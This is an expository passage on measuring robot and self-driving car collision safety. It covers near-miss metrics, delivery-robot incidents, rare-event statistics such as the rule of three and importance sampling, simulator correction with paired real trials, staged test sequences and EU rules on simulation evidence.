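The real robot met pedestrians but didn't hit any, so the check didn't test the injury estimate, which made up almost half of the simulated running cost for CANVAS. Even a robot that hit someone on one run in four would have about a 10% chance of completing eight runs without hitting anyone. The check therefore modestly supports the claim that simulated delivery rates carry over to the real robot, but it provides no support for the simulated injury costs.

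### Near misses

Developers can measure severity only in collisions that happen, and a good robot has few. Near-miss measures also use the episodes without contact. The simplest is the minimum distance, the smallest gap between the robot and an obstacle or person during an episode. Another is the time to collision, the time left before impact if both parties keep their present speed and direction:

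time to collision = gap / closing speed

If the lobby robot is 2 metres from someone standing still and approaches at 1 metre per second, the time to collision is 2 seconds. The time drops to 0.8 seconds if the person is walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second.

A robot that passes 5 centimetres from someone's elbow has a very small minimum distance, but its time to collision may be infinite because its present course would never bring it into contact with them. A robot that speeds towards a glass door and brakes hard half a metre short of it has a short time to collision but a comfortable minimum distance. Developers who record only one of these measures would miss one of these cases.

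The threshold for a near miss should depend on how quickly the robot can stop. A robot that reacts after a third of a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 58 centimetres to stop from 1 metre per second. At that speed, the robot cannot prevent an impact by braking alone once the time to collision falls below about 0.6 seconds.

Near misses are most useful when there are too few collisions to compare. Suppose two policies each make 500 crossings, and the first has one collision while the second has three. If the policies were equally safe, four collisions would be split at least this unevenly 62.5% of the time, so the difference is little evidence that the first is safer. Suppose they also had 20 and 60 near misses. If the near misses were independent, two policies with the same near-miss rate would differ this much less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

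That comparison shows which policy has more near misses. It also shows which will have more collisions only if near misses turn into collisions at a similar rate for both policies, and they may not. A precise warehouse robot can pass 10 centimetres from shelves all day without touching them, while a clumsy robot that usually keeps half a metre away may occasionally drive into them. Traffic engineers have the same problem when they compare junctions with few crashes by counting sharp braking and other conflicts. The number of conflicts per crash differs between places and depends on what counts as a conflict.

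Some evidence suggests that clearance predicts collisions over very short periods. In the VLN-SAFE tests, distances from a depth camera predicted fairly well whether a collision would happen within the next three steps. But those collisions were simulated, and predicting a collision a few steps ahead is different from predicting how often a robot will collide over a year.

There is less evidence from physical machines. At the GoMentum test site, five of the six unsafe track runs, including the only collision, came in the two tests with the closest simulated approaches. Simulated near misses therefore helped predict real ones, but one collision is not enough to estimate how often near misses become crashes. Close approaches by Spot, the four-legged robot, can't be used to estimate this either, because its built-in avoidance system intervened at 10 centimetres.

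### Harm without contact

Some harm never appears as a collision, no matter how well the simulator detects contact. On 12 September 2025, a Serve Robotics delivery robot repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), the robot then stopped abruptly and Chaney ran into it while trying to get past. Chaney also said, in ABC7's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), that the robot backed into him.

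According to Disability Scoop, Serve said that a safety system designed to predict pedestrians' movements and give way to them had instead made the robot block Chaney. The full stop was the robot's fail-safe response to a person nearby. A collision count would include, at most, the contact at the end of this encounter. Li and colleagues didn't assign fault to stationary vehicles in their car simulations, so under their rule even that contact would not have been the robot's fault if it had already stopped. If Chaney had braked in time, the count would have been zero, although the robot would still have kept him from using the pavement.

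A robot can also injure people it never touches. In Tallinn on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and a city bus braked sharply to avoid it. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The bus and the robot did collide, as Loštšin (2026) reports in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, but the passengers fell because the bus braked. Starship, which operated the robot, said that the robot had misread the signal and blamed the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the position of the traffic lights, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* (2026).

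A simulator that treats the bus as a solid box would record this as one collision, or none if the bus stopped in time, and would omit the injured passengers either way. It could still give a warning by recording how hard other vehicles had to brake for the robot. It could also record how long a robot kept a wheelchair user waiting or how much of the pavement the robot left free.

Tests with one robot at a time would miss some of these problems too. In Chicago in August 2026, a cluster of delivery robots from the company Coco blocked a pavement. *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (ABC7, 2026) reports Coco's explanation that a deployment error made several of them change route at once as they left their station. Each robot might have passed a simulated test on an otherwise empty pavement.

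Chicago now collects evidence of this kind from residents. About 100 delivery robots operate there, and the city has added a category for them to its 311 line for non-emergency complaints, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. The number of complaints is a rough measure because it depends on who calls, but it can include a blocked wheelchair or a frightened pedestrian that would not appear in the robot's collision log.

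## Estimating rare collisions from simulated and real trials

A lobby robot that is nearly ready for use may go weeks without hitting anything, so its real trials contain few collisions or none. A simulator can run thousands of lobby crossings overnight, but these measure only how often the simulated robot collides. Statistical methods can combine the two kinds of evidence, and how much they help depends mainly on how closely simulated and real results agree on the same tests.

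### What a clean record shows

Suppose the robot completes n crossings without a collision. If its true collision rate per crossing is p, and the crossings are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate still allowed is then the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

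p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a robot completes n crossings without a collision, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean crossings, the bound is 1%. The robot may be much safer than that, but lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean crossings, or 300 hours of supervised driving at LoCoBot's pace of six minutes per episode.

For very short trials, it is better to solve the equation exactly than to use the 3/n approximation. The real Segway in the CostNav study hit no pedestrians in eight runs, which gives an upper bound of 31% on the probability of a collision per run. A single collision raises the approximate bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a team would need about 474 crossings with one collision to support the same claim as 300 with none.

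The crossings must also be independent, and in practice they often aren't. Suppose a team arranges the lobby in 30 ways and drives each arrangement ten times. If the arrangement almost entirely determines whether the robot collides, the team effectively has 30 independent trials instead of 300, and the bound is nearly 10%.

The same rule applies in a simulator. If a simulated robot completes 300,000 crossings without a collision, its collision rate in the simulator is below about 0.001%, but this result alone sets no upper limit on the real robot's rate.

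### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars, with miles in place of crossings. The death rate on US roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

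That figure is a minimum because it assumes nobody dies. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. If the rate were the same as for human drivers, the cars would have to cover 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. Estimating the rates of less severe outcomes takes much less driving because they are more common. For the RAND report's rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula gives about 4 million miles without a reported injury.

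One fleet has since covered almost exactly RAND's minimum distance. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
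| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes, where the human rate predicts about 58. The 95% interval for a count of 3 goes up to only about 9, which is still 85% below the human figure, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

Deaths are harder to judge. Waymo includes them in the last row but doesn't report them separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The fleet has driven close to RAND's 275 million miles, but if there were any deaths, that distance isn't enough to support a claim about them. If there were none, it would show only that the fleet was no worse than the human average.

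The more serious doubts about the table concern its comparison with human drivers, who leave many crashes unreported. The benchmark corrects for this only in the injury row. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives similar results for injuries. It covered about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only the 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% below.

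The results varied by city. In San Francisco, IIHS found that Waymo had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, while Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they may both be right, but the gap shows how much the result depends on which crashes are counted. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

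Waymo's record is good evidence that its fleet has injured fewer people per mile than human drivers would have. Waymo estimated in September 2026 that it had prevented at least 841 injuries. But such evidence can be collected only after the cars are on the road. It also combines many versions of the software, because each version alone would have too few miles. Waymo therefore uses a separate process to decide whether a new version is ready for release. The maker of a lobby robot has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it has to start a new record after every major change to the policy.

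### Simulating dangerous situations more often

Even in a simulator, ordinary crossings are an inefficient way to study rare collisions. Suppose someone steps out from behind a pillar in 1% of real crossings. The simulated robot hits that person one time in ten and never collides otherwise, so its collision rate is 0.1%. A thousand ordinary simulated crossings will include about ten in which someone steps out and, on average, one collision. The estimated collision rate could easily be zero or twice the true value.

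Importance sampling makes the dangerous situations more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. The estimate is

rate = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where N is the number of simulated runs, xᵢ is the situation in run i, and Yᵢ is 1 if that run ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't. p(x) is how often the situation occurs in the real lobby, and q(x) is how often it occurs in the simulated tests. The ratio p/q is the weight of the run.

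In the lobby example, the developer could have someone step out in half of the 1,000 crossings. The robot would then collide about 50 times. Each collision gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, which is again 0.1%. The estimate is the same on average, but its standard error, the typical size of its random error, falls from 0.1 to 0.014 percentage points. It would take about 53,000 ordinary crossings to get that precision.

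The saving depends on knowing where the danger is. Suppose the robot also drives into a glass door in one of every thousand ordinary crossings, which roughly doubles its true collision rate to 0.2%. Only 500 of the simulated crossings are ordinary, and there is a 61% chance that the robot never hits the door in any of them. The developer would then typically report a rate of about 0.1%, with a small standard error. If the robot hits the door once, that collision has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, and adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. The method is still right on average over many repetitions, but a single set of runs will usually give too low a figure.

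Because collisions are rare, developers often use adaptive search to find dangerous situations in simulation. They run a batch of tests, see which came closest to a collision, and make similar tests more common in the next batch. After several rounds, most tests may end in a collision, but that share is not a collision rate because the search favored dangerous tests. To estimate the rate in real use, a developer has to weight each test by its probability in real use divided by its probability under the search.

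For cars, the search often starts with a surrogate, a simple model of how a car drives, which is used to predict which situations are likely to be dangerous. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) warns that relying on one surrogate is risky, because the car under test may behave quite differently, and so it mixes tests suggested by several surrogates. For a robot, a mixture like this may include tests of a hazard, such as glass doors, that a single surrogate would miss.

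The same paper also corrects for chance imbalances in the mixture. In the lobby example, the developer meant half of the 1,000 crossings to include someone stepping out. If the random draw produced 520, collisions will probably be slightly too common. Because the developer knows the intended number, they can subtract the expected effect of the extra 20. The number of crossings with someone stepping out is then a control variate, a quantity that varies with the result and has a known true average. The paper finds the size of the correction by linear regression, which becomes difficult when many features describe each test.

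Importance sampling requires the real frequency p(x), which no simulator can supply. If the developer assumes that people step out in 1% of crossings and the real figure is 3%, the robot's collision rate from this cause is three times the estimate, however carefully they have simulated the robot's reaction. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) make this objection to earlier work that used importance sampling to certify self-driving software. They argue that the guarantees can be biased because the real mix of situations is hard to reproduce.

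### More runs do not remove bias

The error of a simulated collision rate has two parts. If the simulated robot's true rate is s and the real robot's is r, the average squared error after N ordinary runs is

(s − r)² + s(1 − s)/N

More runs shrink the second term. The first term doesn't contain N at all.

Suppose a robot collides in 4% of simulated crossings and 14% of real ones. The 95% interval for the simulated rate is about 3.1% to 4.9% after 2,000 crossings and about 3.9% to 4.1% after 200,000. Both intervals are about 10 percentage points below the real rate, even though the second looks much more trustworthy. Importance sampling would reach the narrow interval with fewer crossings but leave the same error, because its weights adjust for how often each situation occurs, not for how the simulator handles it.

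### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

A developer can measure the first term by running some tests both in simulation and on the real robot. The corrected estimate is

corrected rate = (average of all simulated runs) + (average of real minus simulated outcomes in the paired trials)

Suppose the simulated robot collides in 4% of 2,000 crossings. The developer then chooses 40 crossings at random from the same population and repeats them on the real floor. In these 40 crossings, the real robot collides six times (15%) and the simulated one twice (5%). The simulated rate was too low by 10 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 4% + 10% = 14%.

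The corrected estimate of 14% is preferable to the 15% from the real robot alone because it accounts for the difficulty of the 40 paired crossings. The simulated robot did slightly worse in those 40 than in the full 2,000, which suggests that they were a little harder than average.

Whether the corrected figure is really more precise depends on something that the totals don't show, namely whether the simulated and real collisions happened in the same crossings. Here are the three possibilities, with the precision of each:

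| Simulated collisions that also happened on the real floor | Correlation between paired outcomes | Standard error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.55 | 4.8 points |
| 1 of 2 | 0.22 | 5.9 points |
| 0 of 2 | −0.10 | 6.9 points |

The 40 real crossings alone give an estimate with a standard error of 5.6 points. Adding the 2,000 simulated crossings improves the estimate in the first case but makes it worse in the other two.

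The reason lies in the formula for the variance of a difference. If Y is the real outcome, f the simulated one, σ the standard deviation of each and ρ their correlation, then

Var(Y − f) = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f

The random error of the corrected rate comes from Y − f, the difference between the real and simulated outcomes, while that of the plain real average comes from Y alone. With a large number of simulated runs, the correction reduces the error if ρ, the correlation between Y and f, is greater than σ_f / (2σ_Y), which is about 0.31 in this example. A simulator that matches the overall collision rate but predicts collisions in the wrong crossings therefore makes the estimate noisier.

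Even in the best case, the rough 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from about 5% to 23%. The correction removes the simulator's bias, but the interval is wide because the correction relies on only 40 real trials.

### SureSim's test on robot arms

Statisticians call this kind of correction prediction-powered inference. They introduced it in 2023 for studies with many machine predictions and few human labels, such as classifying galaxies from photographs. Badithela and colleagues applied it to robots under the name SureSim, with simulated runs as the predictions and real runs as the labels.

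SureSim's main contribution is an interval that contains the true average with at least the stated probability for any number of trials. The intervals above rely on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation with only a few dozen trials and a handful of collisions. SureSim's guarantee requires only that each score has a fixed minimum and maximum and that all the test situations are random draws from one population.

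They tested the method on a robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on a plate or in a box. Each attempt earned a score from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. The real tests used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, which the researchers also modelled in a simulator. In each analysis they drew 60 paired tests and added hundreds or thousands of simulated ones with other objects. They compared the result with the best interval from real tests alone:

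| Policy and test | Correlation | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| General policy, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

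In the first test, the interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16, equivalent to saving about a quarter of the real tests. The variance fell by almost half, which would suggest a larger saving, so some of the benefit is probably lost in providing the guarantee. Extra simulated tests also stopped helping fairly soon. For the general policy, about 500 were enough, and beyond that, having only 60 real tests limited the precision.

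The last row is the most relevant to a robot that seldom collides. The arm succeeded almost every time, both in reality and in simulation, so there was hardly any variation for the simulator to predict. The few real failures occurred in different trials from the simulated ones, and subtracting the simulated scores doubled the variance. The same could easily happen with a navigating robot that completes 98% of its crossings without a collision.

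Badithela and colleagues raised the correlation in two ways that would also work for navigation. When a policy made random choices, they used the same random seed for its real and simulated runs. For each real starting position, they also simulated 20 slightly different ones and averaged the scores. For the lobby robot, averaging would mean comparing each real crossing with a simulated collision probability, such as 3 in 20, instead of a single yes or no.

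The guarantee assumes that the paired and the simulation-only tests come from the same population. That may not hold in these experiments, because the extra simulated objects came from a separate online collection. No large set of matching real and simulated objects exists. For the general policy with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. The correction formula therefore gives about 0.78, although the real arm averaged 0.825. If the extra objects are harder than the real ones, the correction has introduced an error. A team testing a robot in a lobby would make the same mistake if it ran its paired trials on quiet mornings and its additional simulations with a lunchtime crowd.

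All of these results are about robot arms handling objects, not collisions. The approach is spreading within that field. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a small number of paired real runs to calibrate simulated scores for delicate tasks such as fitting a block into a slot.

### Control variates for self-driving cars

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, developed a closely related method at Nvidia and tried it on self-driving cars. They treat the simulated result as a control variate and multiply it by an adjustable number β:

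estimate = (average of Y − βf over the paired trials) + (average of βf over the extra simulated runs)

With β = 1, this is the paired correction. With β = 0, it ignores the simulator and reports the real average. The best β depends on how closely the two outcomes move together, so a useless simulator gets a β near zero and does little damage. With n paired trials, k extra simulated runs and the best β, the variance is

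(1/n) × [1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)] × Var(Y)

With unlimited simulated runs, the share of variance removed equals the square of the correlation between simulated and real outcomes, so a moderate correlation helps little. A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance, 0.7 removes about half and 0.9 removes 81%. A developer could reduce the number of real trials by the same percentages for the same precision.

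Luo and colleagues estimated the average distance to the nearest other vehicle on real drives through intersections, using 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 additional simulated ones. The correlation between the paired results was above 0.99, and the simulated drives cut the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Without them, the same precision would have required 807 real drives.

This is a much larger saving than SureSim's, but the test was also much easier. The simulator rebuilt each scene from the recording of the real drive, and the same policy drove in simulation and in reality. The two measures were how close the nearest vehicle came and how far the car was from the centre of its lane. The first must have depended largely on where the other vehicles were, which the simulator took from the recording. Neither measures how often the car hits something.

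Results were weaker for a near-miss measure. Luo and colleagues compared a simple simulation, with traffic on fixed paths, to a more computationally intensive one with traffic that reacts. They measured how often the time to collision fell below one second. At intersections, the correlation between the two was only about 0.43. With their 565 paired runs and 1,320 extra runs, the formula gives a variance reduction of about 13%.

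Simulation barely improved the estimate for a four-legged robot walking at a commanded speed, where the measure was the error in that speed. Across 200 paired trials, the correlation between simulated and real errors was 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs lowered the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used some of the pairs to train a formula that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6%, because the pairs used for training could not also be used in the estimate. They equate the gain with running 38% more real trials, but that figure seems to leave out the training pairs.

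Badithela and colleagues also object that the method estimates β and the variance from the same small set of pairs, and that if the variance estimate is too low, the interval will be too narrow. When they tested the method on pairs of simulators, where they could check the answer, its intervals missed the true value more often as they added simulated runs. They therefore don't count it among the methods with a guarantee. Luo and colleagues note that their method estimates average performance and may miss rare, dangerous cases.

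### Why rare collisions save so little

The correlation between simulated and real collisions depends on how common collisions are. In a rover experiment by Sohail and colleagues, the real rover failed in 72% of the comparisons, and the correlation between simulated and real outcomes was 0.53. With unlimited simulated runs, a control variate could have removed 28% of the variance of the estimate.

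If only 1% of situations led to a real failure and the simulator's error rates stayed the same, most of the failures it predicted would not happen in reality. The correlation between simulated and real outcomes would fall to 0.20, so a control variate could remove at most 4% of the variance. Correction by paired trials therefore works best for robots that collide often, whose collision rates are already easy to measure with real trials alone.

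The correction fails if no collision occurs in the paired trials. Suppose a robot collides in 100 of 100,000 simulated crossings, a rate of 0.1%, and 40 paired trials contain no collision either in simulation or in reality. Every difference between real and simulated outcomes is then zero, so the correction and its estimated variance are also zero. The ordinary formulas would give a collision rate of 0.1%, plus or minus 0.02 percentage points.

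That interval is far too narrow. By the rule of three, 40 clean pairs are consistent with false passes in up to about 7% of crossings, so the real collision rate could be 70 times the estimate. If the real rate is 0.5%, 40 real crossings will contain no collision about four times out of five, and the developer will conclude that the simulator needs no correction. Otherwise, even one false pass will add 2.5 percentage points to the estimate, putting it far above the real rate.

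A method with a guarantee, such as SureSim, avoids the false confidence by giving a wide interval, but it can't supply the missing information. To show that false passes occur in less than 0.1% of crossings, a team needs about 3,000 pairs of simulated and real crossings with no false passes. The simulator doesn't reduce the number of real crossings needed, since about 3,000 without a collision would be enough to show that the collision rate is below 0.1%.

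Collisions are rare, and comparing distances instead only partly avoids this problem. Every crossing has a minimum distance, so even 40 pairs of simulated and real crossings can be enough to show that the real robot passes, say, 6 centimetres closer to obstacles than the simulated one. But the corrected result is still an average distance and, like any near-miss measure, doesn't give a collision rate.

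Staging dangerous situations is a better use of scarce real trials. Badithela and colleagues suggest choosing real tests where the simulator is likely to be most wrong, though they haven't yet tried it. In the lobby, a team could have a padded dummy step out from behind the pillar in 300 real crossings. If the robot never hits it, the collision rate in that situation is below about 1%. Since the situation arises in only 1% of crossings, it adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. Showing this without staging would take about 30,000 crossings. However, the staged trials don't measure the collision rate in the other 99% of crossings, which would include any hazard nobody thought of, such as a glass door.

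## Test sequences from simulator to public space

Staged trials can't cover a hazard that nobody thought of, so a developer needs several kinds of test before a robot is used in public. The order of the tests also matters, because later ones can show whether earlier ones were reliable. For the lobby robot, a team could draw on the method Fremont and colleagues used at GoMentum and on the rules European authorities use to judge simulations of driverless cars.

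### Seven stages for one lobby robot

The numbers in this plan are illustrative. The team should set the limits in the last column before it sees any results, because it will be tempted to explain away bad results afterwards.

| Stage | What goes in | What the team measures | What stops progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define a collision | Robot's outline, contact rule, simulator settings | Whether deliberate contacts register | A contact that goes unrecorded |
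| 2. Check the simulator | 60 crossings, each run in a replica and in the closed lobby | Agreement of results, clearance, stopping distance | Any false pass |
| 3. Search for failures | Thousands of simulated crossings with varied people, objects and light | Failures, and how close other runs came to failing | A serious failure without a fix |
| 4. Use a test course | 20 simulated failures and 40 random passes, three runs each | Contacts and clearance | Any contact with a dummy |
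| 5. Run a pilot | 1,000 public crossings with an attendant | Contacts, near misses, interventions | A person hit, or saved only by the attendant |
| 6. Rebuild incidents | Logs from the pilot | Whether the simulator reproduces each incident | An incident it can't reproduce |
| 7. Repeat after changes | New software, parts or surroundings | The same quantities as before | A result outside the original limits |

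In the first stage, the team can drive both the physical robot and the simulated one gently into a wall, a chair leg and a trolley, and let them clip a box while turning. If the simulator registers all 20 of these contacts but the real bumper registers only 14, the real log would miss about 30% of such contacts, and the simulator would look too pessimistic even though it was right. The team should also record collision steps, collision events and the sliding setting, as VLN-SAFE recommends.

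A test sequence needs a list of every difference between the simulated program and the one on the robot, because a collision count for the first wouldn't necessarily apply to the second. When Chua and colleagues moved their object-finding system to the four-legged robot Spot, they removed an image-processing step that was too slow. They also lowered the confidence threshold for reporting an object from 0.5 to 0.3 in one detector and 0.35 in another, and the depth range fell from 5 metres to 3.

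If the second stage produces sixty pairs without a false pass, the rule of three puts the false-pass rate at no more than about 5% of crossings. That is enough to catch a badly wrong simulator but not to approve a robot. The team can also use the pairs to correct the simulated collision rate. If a false pass occurs, the team should repair the simulator and then check it on new crossings. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), European Commission guidance on the car rules, likewise advises against validating a simulator on the scenarios used to calibrate it.

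For the search, Fremont and colleagues wrote a short program in Scenic, a language for describing test situations and how likely each one is. A second tool, VerifAI, drew situations from that description, ran them in the simulator and gave each run a score, ρ, for how comfortably it met the safety rule. If the lobby rule is that a moving robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from people, the score could be

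ρ = smallest distance to a person − 0.3

A run with a closest distance of 0.45 metres scores 0.15, and one with 0.10 metres scores −0.20, which is a violation. The team can use the score to find runs that nearly failed, which would look like any other pass if the team counted only collisions.

Thousands of runs may produce hundreds of failures with the same cause, so the team can group similar failures and test a few from each group on the course. The 40 passes should be a random sample, because a team choosing by hand would probably pick the ones it expected to go well. If none of the 40 fails on the course, the team can be 95% confident that false passes make up less than about 7% of simulated passes.

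The course could borrow from the European Commission's rule for cars that park themselves at up to 30 kilometres per hour, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Its tests place an object in the car's path behind a curve, on a ramp and in a parking space. The object represents the smallest road user that the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. The lobby team could copy the positions, but it should choose the dummy by who uses the building, so that a robot that can't detect a crawling toddler is still tested with a dummy of that size.

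### Interventions and incidents

An attendant makes a pilot safer but also prevents some of the collisions that the team wants to count. In Chua and colleagues' 66 trials, the operator stopped Spot twice as it tried to walk through glass, and in five other trials the robot entered an off-limits area. Excluding those seven trials raises the success rate from 45.5% to 50.8% and narrows the gap with the simulated rate from 8.4 percentage points to 3.1. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring how well the robot finds objects, but they are probably the most important trials for judging safety, and a collision count would include none of them.

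The lobby team should therefore log the robot's speed, its distance from the obstacle and its latest command each time the attendant intervenes. Suppose the robot crosses the lobby 1,000 times with no contact and 12 interventions. Without an attendant, the collision rate on those crossings could have been from 0 to 1.2%, depending on how many of the 12 would have ended in contact. If the team can't tell from the log whether the robot would have made contact, the cautious choice is to count the case as a collision.

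The log should also include near misses. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, summarises a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in recorded driving. Following distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. These results support recording both measures, although they come from cars rather than robots.

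Rebuilding an incident in simulation tests the simulator as much as the robot. Suppose the attendant stopped the lobby robot in front of a glass door. If the simulated depth camera treats glass as an ordinary surface, the simulated robot will stop by itself and the simulation won't reproduce the incident. The team then knows the robot's earlier passing results near glass are unreliable, and it has to correct the camera model and rerun those tests.

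After a fix, the team can replay the recorded encounter to check whether the robot now detects the person sooner. But the recorded pedestrian won't respond to the robot's new route, so the team needs pedestrians that react, or a dummy, to find out how the rest of the encounter would go.

A robot can change even when nobody modifies it. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear, material fatigue and temperature among the effects that simulators usually omit, and wear can change a robot's stiffness and the play in its joints. The team should therefore repeat its braking tests on a schedule, as well as after it replaces a wheel or updates the software.

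### Real hardware in a partly simulated world

Between a full simulation and the test course, a team can replace simulated parts with real ones a few at a time.

| Test | What is real | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | Navigation software | Faulty decisions and route planning | Slow onboard computer, poor sensors, weak brakes |
| Hardware in the loop | Software and onboard computer | Late decisions, lost messages, overload | What a real camera sees, how the robot moves |
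| Real robot, virtual pedestrians | Computer, motors, brakes and floor | Late braking, wheel slip, unstable steering | Real people's appearance and reactions |
| Test course with dummies | Everything except the people | Failure to detect the dummy, real contact | How people respond to the robot |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the robot's own computer receives simulated sensor data and sends its commands back to the simulator. Suppose a desktop computer takes 0.1 seconds to make a decision and the onboard one takes 0.35. At 1 metre per second, the robot travels an extra 25 centimetres before it reacts. Chua and colleagues could also have used such a test to find that their image-processing step was too slow before they took a robot onto the floor.

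It wouldn't necessarily have revealed their other problem, that motion blur and distortion made the detectors miss objects as prominent as wheelie bins. The simulated images would have to include the same blur and distortion, because feeding perfect images to real hardware tests the computer but not the camera.

In tests with virtual pedestrians, the real robot drives across an empty floor while a program inserts people into its sensor data. Nobody gets hurt if the robot brakes too late, so the team can test situations that would be too dangerous with a real person. The program also starts the virtual person at exactly the right moment, whereas someone had to start the dummy at GoMentum by hand.

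The results depend on where the program inserts the person. It can draw them into the camera image, which tests detection to the extent that the drawing is realistic, or add them to the software's list of detected objects. The second method is simpler but skips detection, so it would have missed the detection failure that preceded the collision at GoMentum.

Mixed tests can also produce false alarms. If the program places the virtual person according to the robot's own position estimate and that estimate jumps by 20 centimetres, the person jumps too. The robot may then swerve in response to a movement no real pedestrian would make. Measuring the robot's position with an independent tracking system avoids this.

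Names such as "vehicle in the loop" don't specify which parts of a test were real, so Lambertenghi and colleagues, in their review of 235 studies, record six parts separately: the surroundings, other road users, sensing, position estimation, motion and the control computer. They warn that adding real parts doesn't by itself show that simulated and physical verdicts agree. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one of sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. When a study measures only one, it is hard to tell whether an improvement in, say, the camera images affected safety.

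### What the EU asks of a simulator

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the conditions for type approval of driverless cars, which a manufacturer needs to sell a model in the EU. A note in the regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible safety target. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this through real-world driving alone, so it has good reason to want simulated evidence to count.

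Part 4 of the EU regulation's third annex sets out how to assess the credibility of simulation evidence. The assessment covers how the manufacturer manages versions of the simulator, the expertise of the manufacturer's staff, the simulator's purpose and limits, the origin of the data, and technical checks. These checks include verification, which tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with the real world.

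The manufacturer chooses the measures for validation. The regulation's examples include detection rates, positions, speeds, time to collision and the moment when braking begins. The manufacturer also sets the required level of agreement, and must justify it for the purpose of the test and show that the simulator reaches it. If the simulated results are uncertain, it must add a safety margin. The manufacturer documents all of this in a "simulation handbook" for the approval authority, which must assess the documents and may carry out its own physical tests.

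EU law therefore requires manufacturers to validate simulated results that they use as evidence for approval. But it sets no maximum rate of false passes, and its example measures do not include collisions. A manufacturer could propose that close agreement on speed and braking is enough, and the authority would have to decide whether that also makes the simulated collisions credible.

After approval, manufacturers must notify authorities without delay of collisions that cause an injury needing medical help, an airbag deployment or damage above a threshold. Each year they must also show that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before sale. This comes close to testing whether the original prediction was right. However, the reporting threshold would leave out minor contacts, so a lobby robot that bruised people's shins every week might never trigger a report.

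### How to measure agreement

Ciuffo and colleagues offer voluntary guidance on how to carry out the comparison. They ask the manufacturer to state the conditions under which it has compared the simulator with reality, and how far the intended tests go beyond those conditions. If the paired lobby runs used a dry floor and speeds up to 1 metre per second, for example, a simulated crossing at 1.5 metres per second on a wet floor is an extrapolation.

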